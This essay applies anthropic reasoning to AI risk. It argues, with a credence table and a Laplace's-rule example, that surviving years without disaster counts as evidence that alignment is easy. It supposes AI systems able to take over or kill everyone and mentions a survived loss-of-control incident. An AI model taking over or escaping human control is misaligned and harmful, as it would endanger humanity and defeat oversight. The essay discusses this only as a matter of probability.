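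People defend the anthropic shadow by comparing it to survivorship bias. If a researcher looks for ten people on a Mediterranean diet who have reached 100, he learns nothing about the diet from their long lives, because he would have found such people even if it were unhealthy. But Thomas points out that if the researcher had chosen ten young people on the diet at random and all of them reached 100, that would be strong evidence for the diet. The second case seems closer to ours, because nobody searched through many planets for one with a long history and then put humanity there.

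### When survivors exist whatever the danger

The comparison with a search is harder to dismiss if many planets or branches exist. *Against Anthropic Shadow* uses Russian roulette to make a case similar to Thomas's. A player who picks one of two guns without knowing which is safer, and survives, can infer that she probably picked the safer one, even though she could not have observed her own death. But the paper makes this claim only for a single world. With many worlds, there will be survivors somewhere whichever gun is safer.

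In an online discussion of a post by Rose (2024), also called *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, participants calculated how much difference this makes. One participant, trammell, compared a planet where the risk of extinction is 1/2 per period with one where it is 1/10, starting from even credence. If there is one planet and history has at most two periods, someone alive in the second period should reduce her credence in the higher risk to about 36 percent. The two main rules for reasoning about one's place among all observers both give this figure. Lukas Finnveden replied that they give different answers if there are two planets. The rule that one should reason as if drawn at random from everyone who ever lives gives 38.5 percent, while the other still gives about 36. Survival is evidence of safety under both rules, and the difference between them is small.

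The same test works for branches. Suppose that in each surviving branch as many people live after the danger from AI as before it, and that a survivor reasons as if she were drawn at random from the people in all branches, weighted by branch. If alignment was easy and 99 percent of the weight survives, survivors make up about 50 percent of the total. If it was hard and 1 percent survives, they make up about 1 percent. A survivor who started out thinking the two cases equally likely should then be 98 percent sure that alignment was easy, compared with 99 percent under the simple calculation.

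She would have to compare herself only with other survivors to learn nothing from surviving. She would then start from the fact that survivors exist, which is true on both hypotheses, and stay at 50 percent. Probably nobody has argued for this rule, as trammell noted of the similar rule for planets. It would also be hard to limit to AI, because anyone who reasons this way has Adlam's problem and can't learn about physics from experiments either.

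*Doomsday and Objective Chance* (Thomas 2021) develops a version of Lewis's principle about known chances. In a later paper, Thomas argues that people should follow it in ordinary situations, and not let their reasoning about a coin depend on how many people would exist if it landed heads. A survivor who follows him can treat the surviving share on each hypothesis as the chance that her branch would survive, and update as she would if hers were the only branch.

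### Years without an AI disaster

A year without catastrophe is therefore evidence of safety if a real danger could have caused one that year. How much people learn from such a year depends on what they were unsure about. Suppose two people are worried about a period in which an AI system could take over at any time. The first knows that the chance of doom is 10 percent each year, decided separately in each branch, as if by a quantum coin. The second thinks the yearly chance is equally likely to be 1 percent or 20 percent, depending on a fact about alignment that is the same in every branch.

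| Years without a disaster | Chance of doom next year if known to be 10% | Credence that the yearly chance is 1%, not 20% | Chance of doom next year, averaged over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% | 10.5% |
| 5 | 10% | 74% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 10% | 89% | 3.0% |

The person who knows the yearly chance of catastrophe learns nothing about the next year from having survived the earlier ones. If she thinks the dangerous period lasts ten years, her forecast of survival rises from 35 to 59 percent after five safe years, but only because half of the period is over. The other person becomes more optimistic because she has learned something about alignment, so she can also be more optimistic about branches she will never see.

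A fact can also vary between branches but stay fixed within each. For example, the leading company may have unusually good security in one branch and poor security in another, and outsiders may not know which branch they are in. Safe years would then be evidence that security is good in the survivors' own branch, but wouldn't show that it is good elsewhere.

None of this applies to years in which no system was able to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect doom before such a system exists, so the lack of one up to October 2026 fits their view as well as an optimist's. Thomas discusses an estimate based on the roughly 200,000 years that our species has existed. That record favours a natural extinction risk of one in 100 million per year over a risk of 7 in 100,000 per year by about a million to one. It is strong evidence about asteroids and volcanoes but not about AI, which didn't exist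 for nearly all of that time.

*A Pin and a Balloon* gives the example of a plane full of bullet holes that may fly well on the way back to its base and then crash on landing, because landing puts new strain on the damaged parts. Years of using AI systems that couldn't take over are like the flight home. They may show that developers can make such systems fairly reliable, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the first system able to kill everyone works under different conditions, those years haven't tested whether developers can make that system safe.

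People may learn more from incidents they survive than from quiet years. The attack on Hugging Face left a detailed record, and people could have observed it in any branch where it happened. Thomas's result suggests that survivors can use the rate of such incidents without raising it to account for branches where humanity died out. The chance of surviving an incident is a separate question. If someone starts with no idea how likely humanity is to survive a serious loss of control, and then sees it survive three, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 4/5 that it will survive a fourth. But the rule assumes that the fourth will be like the first three, and it might not be if it involves a much more capable system.
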